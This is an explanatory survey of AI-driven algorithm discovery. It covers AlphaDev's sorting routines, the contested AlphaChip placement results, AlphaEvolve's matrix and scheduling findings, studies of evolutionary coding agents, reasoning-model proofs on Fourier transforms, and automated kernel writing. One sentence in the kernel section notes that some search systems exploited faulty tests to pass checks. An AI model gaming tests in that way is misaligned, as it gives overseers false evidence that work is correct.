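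Program length is a poor proxy for speed when a program has branches. AlphaDev's shortest programs for sorting inputs of varying length had 36 to 45 percent fewer instructions than the benchmarks, but the ones it optimized for speed took only 4 to 6 percent less time.

Engineers translated the routines for sorting three, four and five numbers into C++ and submitted them to libc++, a widely used version of the standard C++ library. The maintainers accepted them, making the first change to these routines in more than a decade. The new code sorted five-number lists up to 70 percent faster, but lists of more than 250,000 numbers only about 1.7 percent faster. Long sorts call the short routines many times, but spend most of their time on other work. Mankowitz and colleagues credit the improvement to both the branchless code and the instruction AlphaDev saved. The branchless design probably contributed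 most of it, since sorting networks already had that advantage and removing one instruction out of 18 cannot save much time.

Soon after the paper appeared, Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, gave OpenAI's GPT-4 the human-written program for sorting three numbers and asked how to improve it. GPT-4 suggested deleting the same instruction that AlphaDev had left out. Its task was easier because it started with a nearly optimal program, while AlphaDev had to build one from scratch.

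Mankowitz and colleagues' experiments show how much a good starting point helps. They compared AlphaDev with a search that makes random changes to a program and usually keeps the better versions. Starting from scratch, the random search failed to find the best programs. When it started with a sorting network, it matched AlphaDev on all three fixed list lengths and used less computation. AlphaDev still found faster programs for lists of varying length, and it examined at most 12 million programs, while the random search examined as many as 31 trillion.

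### What AlphaChip places

Google had earlier applied reinforcement learning to chip layout. *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (Mirhoseini, Goldie et al., 2021) introduced the system that Google now calls AlphaChip, which lays out one block of a chip at a time. A block contains macros, which are large parts such as memory arrays, and a huge number of standard cells, which are tiny parts that each do a simple logical operation. AlphaChip places the macros on a grid one by one. Another program then positions clusters of standard cells by treating the wires between parts as springs.

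The layout's score is the negative of a cost. With the weights that Google's engineers later recommended to outside testers, the cost is:

cost = wirelength + 0.5 × density + 0.5 × congestion

Density measures how crowded the parts are, and congestion measures how much of the available space the wires would need. The program estimates the wirelength of a connection as half the perimeter of the smallest box around the points it joins. If these points are at (1, 1), (4, 2) and (2, 6), the box is 3 wide and 5 high, so the estimate is 8. The program adds up these estimates and scales the total.

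This cost is a proxy for the finished chip's speed, power use and area, which engineers can measure properly only after other software has placed every cell and routed every wire.

Unlike most layout programs, AlphaChip can learn from earlier layout problems. Mirhoseini and colleagues pre-trained it on 20 chip blocks before giving it new ones. They reported that it then took under six hours to produce layouts that were as good as or better than those of human engineers on all key measures. It also outperformed the academic program RePlAce and simulated annealing, a method from the 1980s. Simulated annealing repeatedly moves or swaps parts and accepts some changes for the worse, especially early on, to avoid getting stuck at a layout that small changes can't improve.

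### The dispute over AlphaChip

Critics first attacked these comparisons. In 2022 a second group at Google improved the simulated annealing and concluded that it beat AlphaChip. Google did not approve their paper for publication. In 2023 Cheng, Kahng and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, reported that simulated annealing, human experts and a commercial program also beat AlphaChip on public designs.

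AlphaChip's developers replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024) that this was not a test of their method. They objected that the San Diego group had skipped pre-training, stopped training too early and used 26 processes to gather experience instead of 512. The test designs also used older manufacturing technologies than Google's chips. The developers reported that without pre-training, AlphaChip needed 48 hours on Ariane, an open-source processor, to approach the quality it otherwise reached in six.

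*Nature* added a warning to the 2021 paper in September 2023 while it investigated. A year later, it removed the warning and published an addendum by AlphaChip's developers, who also released a pre-trained version of the system. Goldie and colleagues quote the journal's conclusion that there was "little that actually needs correcting". Igor Markov (2024), in *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement*, argued that the addendum resolved none of the main problems. Google had still not released the TPU blocks, the training data or its own simulated annealing code, so outsiders could not repeat the original experiments. He also criticized AlphaChip's objective function for ignoring timing, although the paper claimed timing improvements.

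None of the main parties is neutral. Markov helped write the unpublished Google paper and worked at Synopsys, which sells competing software. Andrew Kahng of the San Diego group helped develop RePlAce. Goldie and colleagues are defending a method they invented.

In *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, Cheng and colleagues repeated their tests with most of the requested changes. A peer-reviewed journal accepted the paper in December 2025. They used Google's pre-trained version, 256 processes to gather experience, twice the suggested training, and designs for a modern 7-nanometer technology. The table shows their results on a 7-nanometer version of Ariane, the one TPU-era test design that Google has made public. The wirelengths are estimates made after all the cells are in place.

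| Method | Cost (lower is better) | Wirelength | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip, pre-trained | 0.761 | 0.94 m | 55 hours |
| Simulated annealing | 0.750 | 0.80 m | 11 hours |
| RePlAce | 1.219 | 0.95 m | 2 minutes |
| Commercial program (Cadence) | 0.946 | 0.75 m | 1 minute |
| Human expert | 1.126 | 0.93 m | not given |

AlphaChip's cost was lower than the 0.787 Google had published for this design, which suggests that Cheng and colleagues ran it properly. Its run time is less informative, because their computers trained it more slowly than Google's. But it used eight GPUs and hundreds of processor threads, while simulated annealing used 80 threads and no GPU.

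The results on three other designs, each in three manufacturing technologies, were more mixed. Simulated annealing had a lower cost-function value than the pre-trained AlphaChip in six of the nine cases and shorter wires in seven. AlphaChip did better in six cases on total negative slack, the sum of how late signals arrive. The commercial program had the shortest wires in eight cases.

The cost predicted the quality of the finished chip poorly. Cheng and colleagues ranked 30 good AlphaChip layouts by cost and by each final measure, then compared the rankings. The correlation, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation, was 0.40 for wirelength, 0.32 for power and only 0.09 for total negative slack. A better search cannot fix this, because it would only find layouts with a lower cost.

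These tests answer most of the objections about training, but the value of pre-training remains uncertain. On the smaller designs, AlphaChip took about as long to reach a good layout with pre-training as without. On a design with 532 macros, training from scratch failed, while the pre-trained version succeeded. According to The Decoder, Google also recommends that users pre-train on their own blocks. Cheng and colleagues tried this with variants of their test designs and got worse layouts than with Google's version, but they had no collection of real blocks like Google's.

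The two sides also disagree about comparisons with commercial software. Goldie and colleagues call the comparison unfair because the program's workings are secret and its newer versions may have borrowed from AlphaChip. Cheng and colleagues found that a 2019 version, which predates AlphaChip's publication, performed similarly on one design. In a blind Google study in May 2020, engineers compared layouts for 20 TPU blocks. They preferred AlphaChip's layouts to those of one leading commercial program on 13 blocks, preferred the program's on four, and rated three as ties. Against another program, AlphaChip won on 15 blocks, lost on one and tied on four. Google says license terms prevent it from publishing such comparisons in full.

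A former Google researcher also alleged fraud in a lawsuit, and Markov repeated the allegation. Goldie and colleagues deny any misconduct. They quote a record in which the researcher told a Google investigator that he had no evidence for his suspicion.

On public designs, the evidence now favors the critics. AlphaChip produces good layouts, but strong older methods usually match or beat it with much less computation. These results don't establish how well it works on Google's own blocks, where Google can train it on earlier generations of similar designs. Markov, one of the critics, considers repeated revisions of one design a valid use. As of November 2025, Cheng and colleagues knew of no published outside reproduction of the original claims.

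Google uses AlphaChip layouts in its chips. By November 2024, Goldie and colleagues had counted 10 in the TPU v5e, 15 in the v5p, 25 in Trillium (the sixth-generation TPU) and seven in Axion (a general-purpose processor). Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* reports that the layouts had shorter wires than the TPU team's own in all three TPU generations, and says that the chip company MediaTek has adapted the method. Markov suggested that Google might be using an inferior tool on unimportant blocks because it was made in-house. Goldie and colleagues call this absurd, given the money at stake, and say that the TPU team took a long time to trust the layouts. The layouts' use in real chips shows that they are good enough to manufacture, but it doesn't show that simulated annealing would have done worse.

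### Training costs and transfer

All three systems need a lot of training for one narrow kind of task. AlphaTensor trained for a week on 64 TPU cores while 1,600 other processes played its game. AlphaDev trained for up to two days on up to 16 TPU cores, with up to 512 processes. AlphaChip's pre-training took 48 hours, before it started on the block engineers wanted to lay out.

The cost matters less when many people can use the result. A sorting routine can be copied for free, whereas each new chip block needs its own layout. The algorithms found by AlphaTensor and AlphaDev are also easy to check, since anyone can multiply out the terms or run the code without access to Google's training system. This may explain why neither system led to a dispute like the one over AlphaChip.

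Each system can reuse what it learned only on closely related problems. Training one AlphaTensor network on many matrix sizes gave better results than training on each size alone, and AlphaChip can use what it learned from earlier chip blocks to lay out new ones. AlphaDev wrote a routine for decoding compressed numbers that was about three times as fast as the human version, but only after it was retrained with a new set of tests. For every new kind of task, people had to redefine the moves and the score.

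## Language models that discover algorithms

A language model that can program can do some of this work. It searches by editing code, so the same model can work on both matrix methods and scheduling rules, although people still have to define the score. Google DeepMind introduced an early system of this kind, FunSearch, in 2023. A language model wrote new versions of one short function, an evaluator ran them, and the best versions went into later prompts. Its best-known result was on the cap set problem, which asks how many points of a grid one can choose without putting three on a line. In eight dimensions, FunSearch found a set of 512 points, up from the previous record of 496.

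*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ et al., 2025) describes FunSearch's successor, which can rewrite whole programs. Both systems use a loop called evolutionary code search.

### How AlphaEvolve works

One of AlphaEvolve's test problems was to fit 26 circles into a square with sides of length 1, without overlaps, so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. The user first writes a program that solves the problem poorly and marks the only blocks of code that AlphaEvolve may change. The marked code has to run, but it can be as simple as a function that always returns the same numbers.

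The user also writes the evaluator, which can return more than one score. For the circles, it only needs to check that none overlap or extend outside the square, then add up their radii.

At the start of a round, AlphaEvolve picks a parent program from its database, along with several other programs as inspiration. It puts their code and scores into a prompt, together with any equations, papers or advice the user has supplied. The language model can also suggest instructions for future prompts, and these instructions evolve in a separate database.

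The model replies with edits to the parent, each of which quotes an exact passage and gives its replacement. In one example, the parent was a program that trains an image classifier. The model added layers to the network and replaced Adam with AdamW, so a single reply changed both the architecture and the optimizer, which earlier systems had searched separately. AlphaEvolve used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to produce many ideas quickly and the slower Gemini 2.0 Pro to contribute occasional better ones.

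The evaluator then runs the new program, starting with small, easy tests. Only programs that do well go on to harder tests, which saves computing time as successive halving does. A separate language model can also grade qualities that are hard to put in a formula, such as simplicity.

Promising programs go into the database. If every parent were the best program so far, the database would soon fill with near-copies of it, so AlphaEvolve borrows from two older methods that keep the programs varied. One, MAP-Elites, sorts programs by some feature and keeps the best of each type. If the feature is length, the best short program might score 2.50 and the best long one 2.63. A new long program that scores 2.60 is discarded, while the short one stays despite its lower score because its approach may lead to a better program. The other method splits the programs into islands, separate populations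 that evolve mostly on their own and occasionally exchange members.

Novikov and colleagues compare the system with FunSearch as follows.

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Code it rewrites | One function, up to 10–20 lines | Whole files, up to hundreds of lines |
| Programming language | Python | Any |
| Time to test one program | Up to 20 minutes on one processor | Hours, on many chips at once |
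| Language models | Small, with no benefit from larger ones | The strongest available |
| Proposals needed | Millions | Thousands |
| Scores | One | Several at once |

Better models and fuller prompts probably explain most of the drop from millions of proposals to thousands. But a search with fewer proposals does not always use less computing. AlphaEvolve can spend around 100 hours of computing on a single program. At that rate, testing 2,000 programs would take 200,000 hours, or about 23 years on one machine.

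### Matrix multiplication and other mathematical records

AlphaTensor played a game in which each move was one term of a multiplication method. AlphaEvolve instead improved a program that searches for such methods. The starting program guessed the lists u, v and w for a chosen number of terms, measured how far the sum of the terms was from the target cube, and used Adam to reduce the difference.

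This kind of program tends to produce near misses, with entries such as 0.497 where an exact method needs 0.5. Over 15 edits, AlphaEvolve added random noise to help the search escape dead ends and a penalty for entries far from a whole or half number. The evaluator ran each version from several random starting points and gave higher scores to programs that often reached a low number of multiplications. It rounded the entries before checking them, so any method that passed was exact.

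The evolved programs beat the best known method for 14 matrix sizes, usually by one to three multiplications. The table shows some of these sizes, and one where AlphaEvolve only matched the record.

| Matrices | Best known before | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| 2×4 times 4×5 | 33 | 32 |
| 3×4 times 4×7 | 66 | 63 |
| 4×4 times 4×4 | 49 | 48 |
| 4×5 times 5×6 | 93 | 90 |
| 5×5 times 5×5 | 93 | 93 |

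The 4×4 result drew the most attention because Strassen's 49 had stood since 1969, but the record needs a careful description. Methods with 48 multiplications already existed. In 1968 Shmuel Winograd published a trick for computing two products at once:

a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ = (a₁ + b₂)(a₂ + b₁) − a₁a₂ − b₁b₂

This takes three multiplications instead of two, but a₁a₂ involves only the first matrix and b₁b₂ only the second, so each can be computed once and reused across a whole row or column of the result. For 4×4 matrices, the total is 32 + 8 + 8 = 48 multiplications. Abraham Waksman reduced this to 46 in 1970.

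Winograd's trick works only if b₂a₂ equals a₂b₂. That is true of numbers but not of matrices, so the trick, unlike Strassen's method, does not work on blocks. AlphaEvolve found the first method with fewer than 49 multiplications that works on blocks in ordinary arithmetic. AlphaTensor's method with 47 multiplications works in the two-element field instead.

The new method, applied recursively five times, multiplies two 1,024×1,024 matrices with 255 million multiplications, about 10 percent fewer than Strassen's 282 million. But its coefficients are complex numbers, and multiplying two complex numbers takes at least three multiplications of real numbers. For matrices of real numbers, these extra multiplications outweigh the saving. In June 2025 Jean-Guillaume Dumas, Clément Pernet and Alexandre Sedoglavic converted the method into an equivalent one without complex numbers, which also needs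 48 multiplications and works in any number system that allows division by 2.

Novikov and colleagues also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems that involve finding an object with some extreme property, such as a tight packing. It matched the best known object in about 75 percent of cases, and many of those objects probably cannot be improved. It beat the record in about 20 percent and fell short in roughly 5 percent.

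The improvements varied widely in size. The total of the 26 circles' radii rose from 2.6340 to 2.6358. A better packing of 12 hexagons inside a larger one cut the larger one's side from 4.000 to 3.942. In 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve arranged 593 equal balls so that they all touch a central ball, one more than before. It also lowered the best known bound from 0.380926 to 0.380924 in a problem of Paul Erdős about how two halves of a set of whole numbers overlap when one half is shifted.

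For many of these problems, AlphaEvolve again evolved search programs. Each program received the best object found so far and had a limited time, such as 1,000 seconds, to improve it. The best programs in the early rounds made large improvements to a poor object, while the best programs in later rounds made fine adjustments. The final object often came from a sequence of programs, none of which could have found it alone.

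### Google's data centers and chips

Google's data centers run a constant stream of jobs, and a scheduler decides which machine gets each one. A machine can run out of processor time while it still has plenty of memory, or the reverse, and the leftover resource then goes to waste. AlphaEvolve looked for a better rule for choosing the machine, using a simulator based on Google's past workloads as its evaluator. The rule it found is short:

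score = −(c + m + c/m + m/c)

Here c is the share of a machine's free processor capacity that the job would use, and m is the share of its free memory. The scheduler ranks the machine with the highest score first. The last two terms add up to 2 when c and m are equal and to more when they differ, so the rule favors machines where the job would use similar shares of both resources.

Suppose a job needs 2 processor cores and 8 GB of memory. On a machine with 8 cores and 32 GB free, c and m are both 0.25 and the score is −2.5. On a machine with 4 cores and 80 GB free, c is 0.5, m is 0.1 and the score is −5.8. The first machine gets the job because its score is higher. On the second, the job would have left 72 GB of memory free but only 2 cores.

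Google deployed the rule across its data centers, where it recovers an average of 0.7 percent of the company's computing resources, equivalent to a large number of machines. Google's engineers preferred the rule to one learned through deep reinforcement learning partly because it is a formula, so they could read it and predict what it would do.

The chip result from 2025 was more modest. AlphaEvolve rewrote the code that describes an arithmetic circuit in the TPU's matrix multiplication unit, removing unneeded bits. TPU designers checked the change and adopted it for an upcoming chip. But the software that turns such code into a physical circuit had independently found the same saving, so the main benefit was catching it earlier.

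A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) listed many more uses. Engineers now regularly use the system when designing TPUs. In two days, it found better rules for deciding which data to keep in a chip's fast memory, work that had previously taken people months. Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, described one of AlphaEvolve's circuit designs as so counterintuitive yet efficient that it went straight into the next generation of TPUs. This does not sound much like the removal of unneeded bits, so it may be a different change.

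The 2025 paper also reports faster kernels for training Gemini. Other companies have used AlphaEvolve too. Klarna, a payments company, used it to double the training speed of one of its largest transformers. Many of the other uses lie outside AI research. AlphaEvolve helped cut errors in detecting genetic variants by 30 percent and raised the share of power-grid problems for which a neural network found a workable solution from 14 percent to over 88 percent. The list of uses is good evidence that the method is versatile, but it is poor evidence of how often the method works, because it contains only successes and gives few details of the baselines.

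### How much the evolution contributes

Novikov and colleagues tested whether a good language model could find the same programs through repeated sampling alone, without a database or islands. They ran ablations, experiments that remove one part of a system at a time, on matrix multiplication and the problem of touching balls. In one version, the model received the same starting program every time, so it could not build on earlier results. This repeated sampling did clearly worse than the full system.

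AlphaEvolve also did worse when it left out the background information in the prompt, left out the model's suggestions for its own instructions, used only a small language model, or could change only a single part of the program. The experiments covered only two tasks that suit AlphaEvolve, with three runs of each version. They support building on earlier programs, but not any particular way of choosing those programs.

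Several free systems now use the same loop and differ mainly in how they make this choice. OpenEvolve keeps a MAP-Elites-style archive. GEPA has the language model write lessons from earlier attempts. ShinkaEvolve rejects programs that are too similar to old ones and learns which of several language models to use. EvoX changes its strategy during the search.

*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) recorded 121 runs of these four systems. Each run had 100 rounds. The tasks were six mathematical problems and ten programming-contest problems, and five language models wrote the edits. The runs produced 10,672 distinct programs, with a record of which program came from which.

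Most of these programs were not ancestors of the final winner. The median lineage from the starting program to the winner was only six steps long on the mathematical problems and four on the contest problems. About 30 percent of the lines of code that the searches added were exact copies of lines deleted earlier in the same lineage, typically five rounds before. This share grew during 118 of the 121 runs.

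The systems most often adjusted numerical settings, which seldom helped. Edits that brought in an outside software library had 3.6 times the odds of raising the score, and changes to the program's basic structure had 1.55 times the odds. The library figure comes from only 104 edits, and library edits were the only category where the language model that labeled the edits often disagreed with people.

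Pelleriti and colleagues then checked how much of the progress was ordinary hyperparameter tuning. They took programs from the middle of mathematical runs and tuned only the numbers in them with Bayesian optimization, using just 24 tests per program. This improved 22 of 36 programs. For 15 of them, the researchers could compare the tuned score with the best score from the whole evolutionary run, and 13 did at least as well. On one geometry problem, evolution reached 0.521 in 100 rounds, while a tuned program from the same run reached 0.886.

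Bayesian optimization had an advantage here because it tuned programs that the search had already written. The results suggest using a language model to find a good structure and then a classical method to set the numbers. Ferreira and colleagues similarly found that their best method for tuning a training run combined a language model with a classical algorithm.

In another experiment, Pelleriti and colleagues took 36 prompts that had each led to a new best program during a run and gave each one to a language model ten more times. The model almost never wrote the same program again, but its new programs typically reached 76 percent of the original score. Much of a breakthrough therefore comes from the prompt, which contains the earlier programs, and the rest depends on chance.

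These runs do not establish which system is best. On one contest problem, OpenEvolve gained 1,606 rating points on hidden tests, while ShinkaEvolve lost 1,610 even though its score on the visible tests had gone up. In a separate study, Gideoni and colleagues found that simple baselines can match elaborate evolutionary systems. In Chen and colleagues' contest to improve a small language model, a method that kept only one program came second overall. The evidence favors letting the model see and improve its earlier work, but gives much less support to complicated ways of managing a population.

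### Algorithms that come with proofs

An evaluator can confirm that a method multiplies 4×4 matrices with 48 multiplications, but because it can run programs only on particular inputs, it cannot establish how an algorithm's running time grows across all input sizes. That requires a proof, and a partial proof has no obvious score for an evolutionary search to improve.

In 2026 general reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, began to invent algorithms and prove such statements about them. On October 6, OpenAI published hundreds of mathematical results from an unreleased model of this kind. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, its most powerful subscription service. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, very roughly estimate that this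 much computing costs $100 to $1,000.

The model produced 372 results from about 4,000 problems. If each failed attempt cost as much as a success, each result would cost about eleven times as much as a single attempt, which is still cheap for a research paper. For 42 percent of the results, OpenAI supplied a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue on computer scientist Lance Fortnow's website, lists 40 groups of results in theoretical computer science alone. Two of them concern the Fourier transform and the multiplication of whole numbers.

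### The Fourier transform and multiplication

The discrete Fourier transform turns a list of N numbers into another list of the same length:

Xₖ = Σⱼ xⱼ ωʲᵏ

Here ω is a number whose Nth power is 1 but whose lower positive powers are not. Engineers use the transform to split a sound into its frequencies, and MRI scanners use it to produce images. It is also the basis of fast methods for multiplying large numbers.

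Long multiplication, as taught in school, multiplies every digit of one number by every digit of the other. For 12 × 34, this gives 1 × 3 = 3 hundreds, 1 × 4 + 2 × 3 = 10 tens and 2 × 4 = 8 ones, which makes 408 after carrying. Two numbers with a million digits each would require a trillion single-digit multiplications.

The transform avoids most of them. The numbers 12 and 34 can be written as 2 + x and 4 + 3x, where x stands for 10. For N = 4, ω is i, the square root of −1, and transforming each number's digits gives the values of its expression at x = 1, i, −1 and −i.

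| x | 2 + x | 4 + 3x | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 7 | 21 |
| i | 2 + i | 4 + 3i | 5 + 10i |
| −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| −i | 2 − i | 4 − 3i | 5 − 10i |

The products are the values of 8 + 10x + 3x², and running the transform backwards recovers the column totals 8, 10 and 3. The method saves no work on numbers this short, but for long numbers it needs only one product per row, so nearly all the work is in the transforms.

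Computing the discrete Fourier transform of N numbers directly from its formula takes about N² operations. The fast Fourier transform (FFT), which Cooley and Tukey published in 1965, takes about N log N. For a million numbers, that is roughly 20 million operations instead of a trillion. In 2021, Harvey and van der Hoeven's *Integer multiplication in time O(n log n)* confirmed a 1971 conjecture that two n-bit numbers can be multiplied in about n log n single-bit operations.

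Most experts thought n log n was the best possible rate for multiplication, but OpenAI's model proved otherwise. Its algorithm multiplies in

O(n (log n)^(1 − ε))

bit operations, where O hides a constant factor and ε is 2⁻¹⁸², a decimal point followed by 54 zeros and then 163. As Harvey (2026), in *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm*, explains, the bound applies to two standard models of computation. One is the multitape Turing machine, an idealized computer that reads and writes symbols on several long tapes. The other is the Boolean circuit, a network of simple logic gates. For the Fourier transform, the October result had the same form, with a larger ε of 10⁻¹³.

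The multiplication algorithm builds directly on Harvey and van der Hoeven's. *What AI math is like* (Buterin, 2026) explains how the new algorithm speeds up the transforms. The algorithm uses lists whose length is a product of different primes, such as 3 × 5 × 7, and arranges each list in a grid with one dimension per prime. It then transforms all the dimensions at once. Steps from different dimensions combine into Walsh transforms, which need little more than sums and differences. The Walsh transform of (3, 1), for example, is (4, 2). In an enormous batch of Walsh transforms, the algorithm can save a tiny fraction of the steps by adding and subtracting partly finished transforms.

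The savings are far too small to notice. Even if both algorithms had the same hidden constants, the October Fourier algorithm would take half as many steps as the FFT only when log N had about three trillion digits. In *Faster Fourier Transform*, Cook (2026) called the result amazing and "of absolutely no practical value, for now".

Harvey objected to jokes about the size of ε. Martin Fürer's 2007 improvement on the 1971 record for multiplication gained a factor smaller than log log n, and later improvements gained even less. Any fixed power of log n, however small, eventually exceeds all of these gains. Harvey also reported that after two weeks of hard work he understood only a small part of the paper, although he had co-written the algorithm it builds on. He relied on Claude Fable 5.1 to explain the paper to him.

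Other people quickly raised ε. By October 12, Big O Speedrun, a website that tracks these records, listed it at about 0.0016 for multiplication and 0.00102 for the Fourier transform, the latter with a proof in Lean. At 0.00102, halving the number of steps would require log N to be a number with about 300 digits, which is still impossible in practice.

### The exact cost of a Fourier transform

On November 24, OpenAI published a much larger improvement for the Fourier transform and also proved that no further improvement of this kind is possible. *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* (Maier, 2026) describes the result, which applies to linear circuits, the standard model for this problem. Each gate multiplies two already available numbers by constants and adds the results. Circuits are compared by their number of gates.

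In this model, a Fourier transform of N numbers needs at least a constant times

N √(log N)

gates, and a circuit with N (log N)^(1/2 + ε) gates is enough for any ε above zero. The theorem covers ordinary Fourier transforms of every length, and Walsh transforms too. Lean has checked both bounds.

The faster method starts with the Walsh transform, processing many inputs together so that a polynomial gives almost every entry of the result exactly. The polynomial is fairly simple, with a degree that grows only like √(log N). The few exceptions are known in advance, and the method corrects them separately. Further steps extend the method to other Fourier transforms.

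The lower bound is harder to prove because a proof must rule out every smaller circuit. Earlier proofs that N log N gates are necessary worked only under restrictions, such as a limit on the size of the constants. The new proof assumes that a smaller circuit exists and uses it to split a large matrix into two simple parts. One part has low rank, meaning that all its rows are combinations of a few patterns of numbers, and the other is mostly zeros. The proof then shows that no such split is possible.

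This does not settle how many operations it takes to multiply whole numbers, because a linear circuit treats each number as a single object, however many digits it has, while the multiplication result is measured in operations on bits.

Matrix multiplication followed the same course. In October, OpenAI's model proved that n×n matrices can be multiplied in about n^2.25 operations for very large n, down from a previous best exponent of 2.371. In November it proved that 2.25, or 9/4, is the lowest possible exponent, according to Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. Applying AlphaEvolve's 48-multiplication method recursively gives an exponent of 2.79, which is slightly better than Strassen's 2.81 but in theory far weaker than 2.25.

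Buterin calls most of the recent AI-discovered algorithms "galactic", meaning their hidden constants are so large that they would be worth using only on inputs far bigger than anyone will ever have. By contrast, AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule saves Google computing power every day, although no theorem supports it.

The November result has not made any Fourier software faster either. The linear-circuit model allows constants that would cause severe rounding errors on a real computer, and it ignores the time spent moving data in and out of memory, which takes up most of the running time of a real FFT. The potential gain is also limited. For a million numbers, log N is about 20 and its square root about 4.5, so ignoring constant factors, even a perfect implementation could be only four to five times faster.

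## Automated writing of GPU and TPU kernels

Moving data in and out of memory limits the speed of many kernels that train and run neural networks. A kernel can do the right arithmetic and still leave most of the chip idle, waiting for data. Engineers make kernels faster by reordering the work, keeping intermediate results close to the processors, and using special instructions that differ between chip generations.

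Kernels suit automated search because a computer can check them. The evaluator runs a new kernel and a slow, trusted program on the same random inputs and compares the answers. The answers can differ slightly because chips round numbers, and adding them in a different order changes the rounding. *JAXBench* (2026), a set of 50 tasks for TPUs, allows an error of 0.01 plus 1 percent of the correct value. The evaluator then times the kernel on the real chip, so it doesn't need a proxy such as the short training runs used in architecture search. Random inputs can still miss rare errors, and some search systems have exploited faulty tests.

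*KernelEvolve* (2025), which describes Meta's system for writing kernels, reports that the company's computers rank ads hundreds of trillions of times a day. At that scale, even slight improvements save millions of dollars. An expert may need two to eight weeks to write a fast kernel for one type of chip, and a new generation of chips arrives every 12 to 18 months.

### How tiling saves time

A GPU has a large memory that is slow to read and much smaller, faster memories next to its processors. Suppose a kernel multiplies two 4×4 matrices, A and B. Each entry of the result depends on one row of A and one column of B, which is eight numbers. If the kernel computes the 16 entries one at a time and fetches the row and column from the slow memory each time, it reads 16 × 8 = 128 numbers from that memory.

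The kernel could instead compute the result in 2×2 blocks, called tiles. Each tile needs two rows of A and two columns of B, or 16 numbers, so the four tiles need only 64. The kernel does the same 64 multiplications either way, but it gets twice as much use out of each number it reads. For N×N matrices and tiles of width T, the total is

numbers read = 2N³ / T

Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026), in *SOL-ExecBench*, use a standard formula to estimate the shortest possible running time:

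time = max(operations / operations per second, bytes moved / bytes per second)

The formula takes the larger of the two times because a chip can calculate and move data simultaneously. The table applies it to two 4,096×4,096 matrices of two-byte numbers. Each second, the hypothetical chip can perform 2,000 trillion operations and read 8 trillion bytes, about the same as NVIDIA's B200 GPU.

| Tile width | Data read | Reading time | Arithmetic time | Shortest possible time |
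|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 275 GB | 34.36 ms | 0.07 ms | 34.36 ms |
| 32 | 8.6 GB | 1.07 ms | 0.07 ms | 1.07 ms |
| 128 | 2.1 GB | 0.27 ms | 0.07 ms | 0.27 ms |
| 512 | 0.5 GB | 0.07 ms | 0.07 ms | 0.07 ms |
| 1,024 | 0.3 GB | 0.03 ms | 0.07 ms | 0.07 ms |

Tiling makes this multiplication up to 500 times as fast, but tiles wider than 512 don't help further because the arithmetic then takes longer than reading the data. Wider tiles can even slow the multiplication, because tiles have to fit in the fast memory and there have to be enough of them to keep the processors busy. A width of 1,024 leaves only 16 tiles for more than a hundred processors, so most of the chip would be idle. The best size depends on the chip, the shapes of the matrices and what else the kernel does at the same time.

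### AlphaEvolve's two kernel results

Google's engineers had written a rule that picks tile sizes for a matrix multiplication kernel used to train Gemini. AlphaEvolve found a better one. The engineers collected the matrix shapes that people at Google used, gave AlphaEvolve half of them, and kept the other half to test the result. Every candidate rule was safe to try, because tile sizes affect a kernel's speed but not the operation it performs.

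Google DeepMind (2025) reports that the new rule made the kernel 23 percent faster on average than the engineers' rule and cut Gemini's total training time by 1 percent. The search took days, while the engineers would have needed weeks or months.

AlphaEvolve also sped up an implementation of FlashAttention, a method that applies tiling to attention. In a text of 32,768 tokens, comparing every query with every key produces about a billion scores, or 2 GB of data, and a layer usually does this many times in parallel. FlashAttention avoids storing the whole table of scores by going through the keys in blocks and keeping three running results for each token: the largest score so far, the sum of the weights, and the weighted sum of the values.

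The weight for each key is e^(score − largest score), which prevents the numbers from getting too big. If the largest score so far is 2 and the next block contains a 5, the kernel multiplies its earlier totals by e^(2 − 5), about 0.05, to put them on the new scale. Apart from rounding, the final result is the same as if the kernel had stored every score.

AlphaEvolve edited low-level GPU code that a compiler had already generated and optimized. Engineers seldom change this kind of code by hand. The speedup was up to 32.5 percent over the compiler's version, but that comparison does not show that the result would beat the best handwritten attention kernels.

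### Speedups over PyTorch

Many later papers report much larger speedups because they start from slower code, usually written in PyTorch, a library researchers use to write neural networks. By default, PyTorch runs each operation as a separate kernel that writes its result to the slow memory, and the next kernel has to read it back. Fusion avoids these intermediate writes and reads by combining several operations in one kernel.

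KernelBench, a popular benchmark from 2025, has 270 PyTorch problems that range from single operations to whole networks. It counts how many kernels are both correct and faster than PyTorch by a chosen factor. *SOLAR* (2026) calculates that ideal kernels would average 4.3 times PyTorch's speed on the single operations and 54.6 times on the level of complete, mostly older networks. Both figures are geometric means, in which doubling the speed on one task and halving it on another cancel out. KernelFoundry, which uses the MAP-Elites method that AlphaEvolve borrowed, averaged 2.3 times PyTorch's speed on KernelBench, according to *AutoKernel* (2026). A kernel can therefore be much faster than PyTorch and still take more than twice as long as an ideal kernel would.

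Meta's KernelEvolve writes kernels for NVIDIA and AMD GPUs and for MTIA, Meta's own chip. It builds a tree of versions and uses their measured speeds to choose which to revise. A language model writes each revision using earlier test results and notes about the hardware. KernelEvolve wrote correct kernels for all 250 problems in KernelBench's first three levels. It also wrote correct kernels for 160 basic PyTorch operations on all three kinds of chip.

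On about ten production tasks, KernelEvolve's kernels were between 1.25 and 17 times as fast as PyTorch. The largest gain was on MTIA, where the existing libraries are less mature. Gains were smaller on simple operations such as division, where the new kernel was no faster than the output of PyTorch's compiler.

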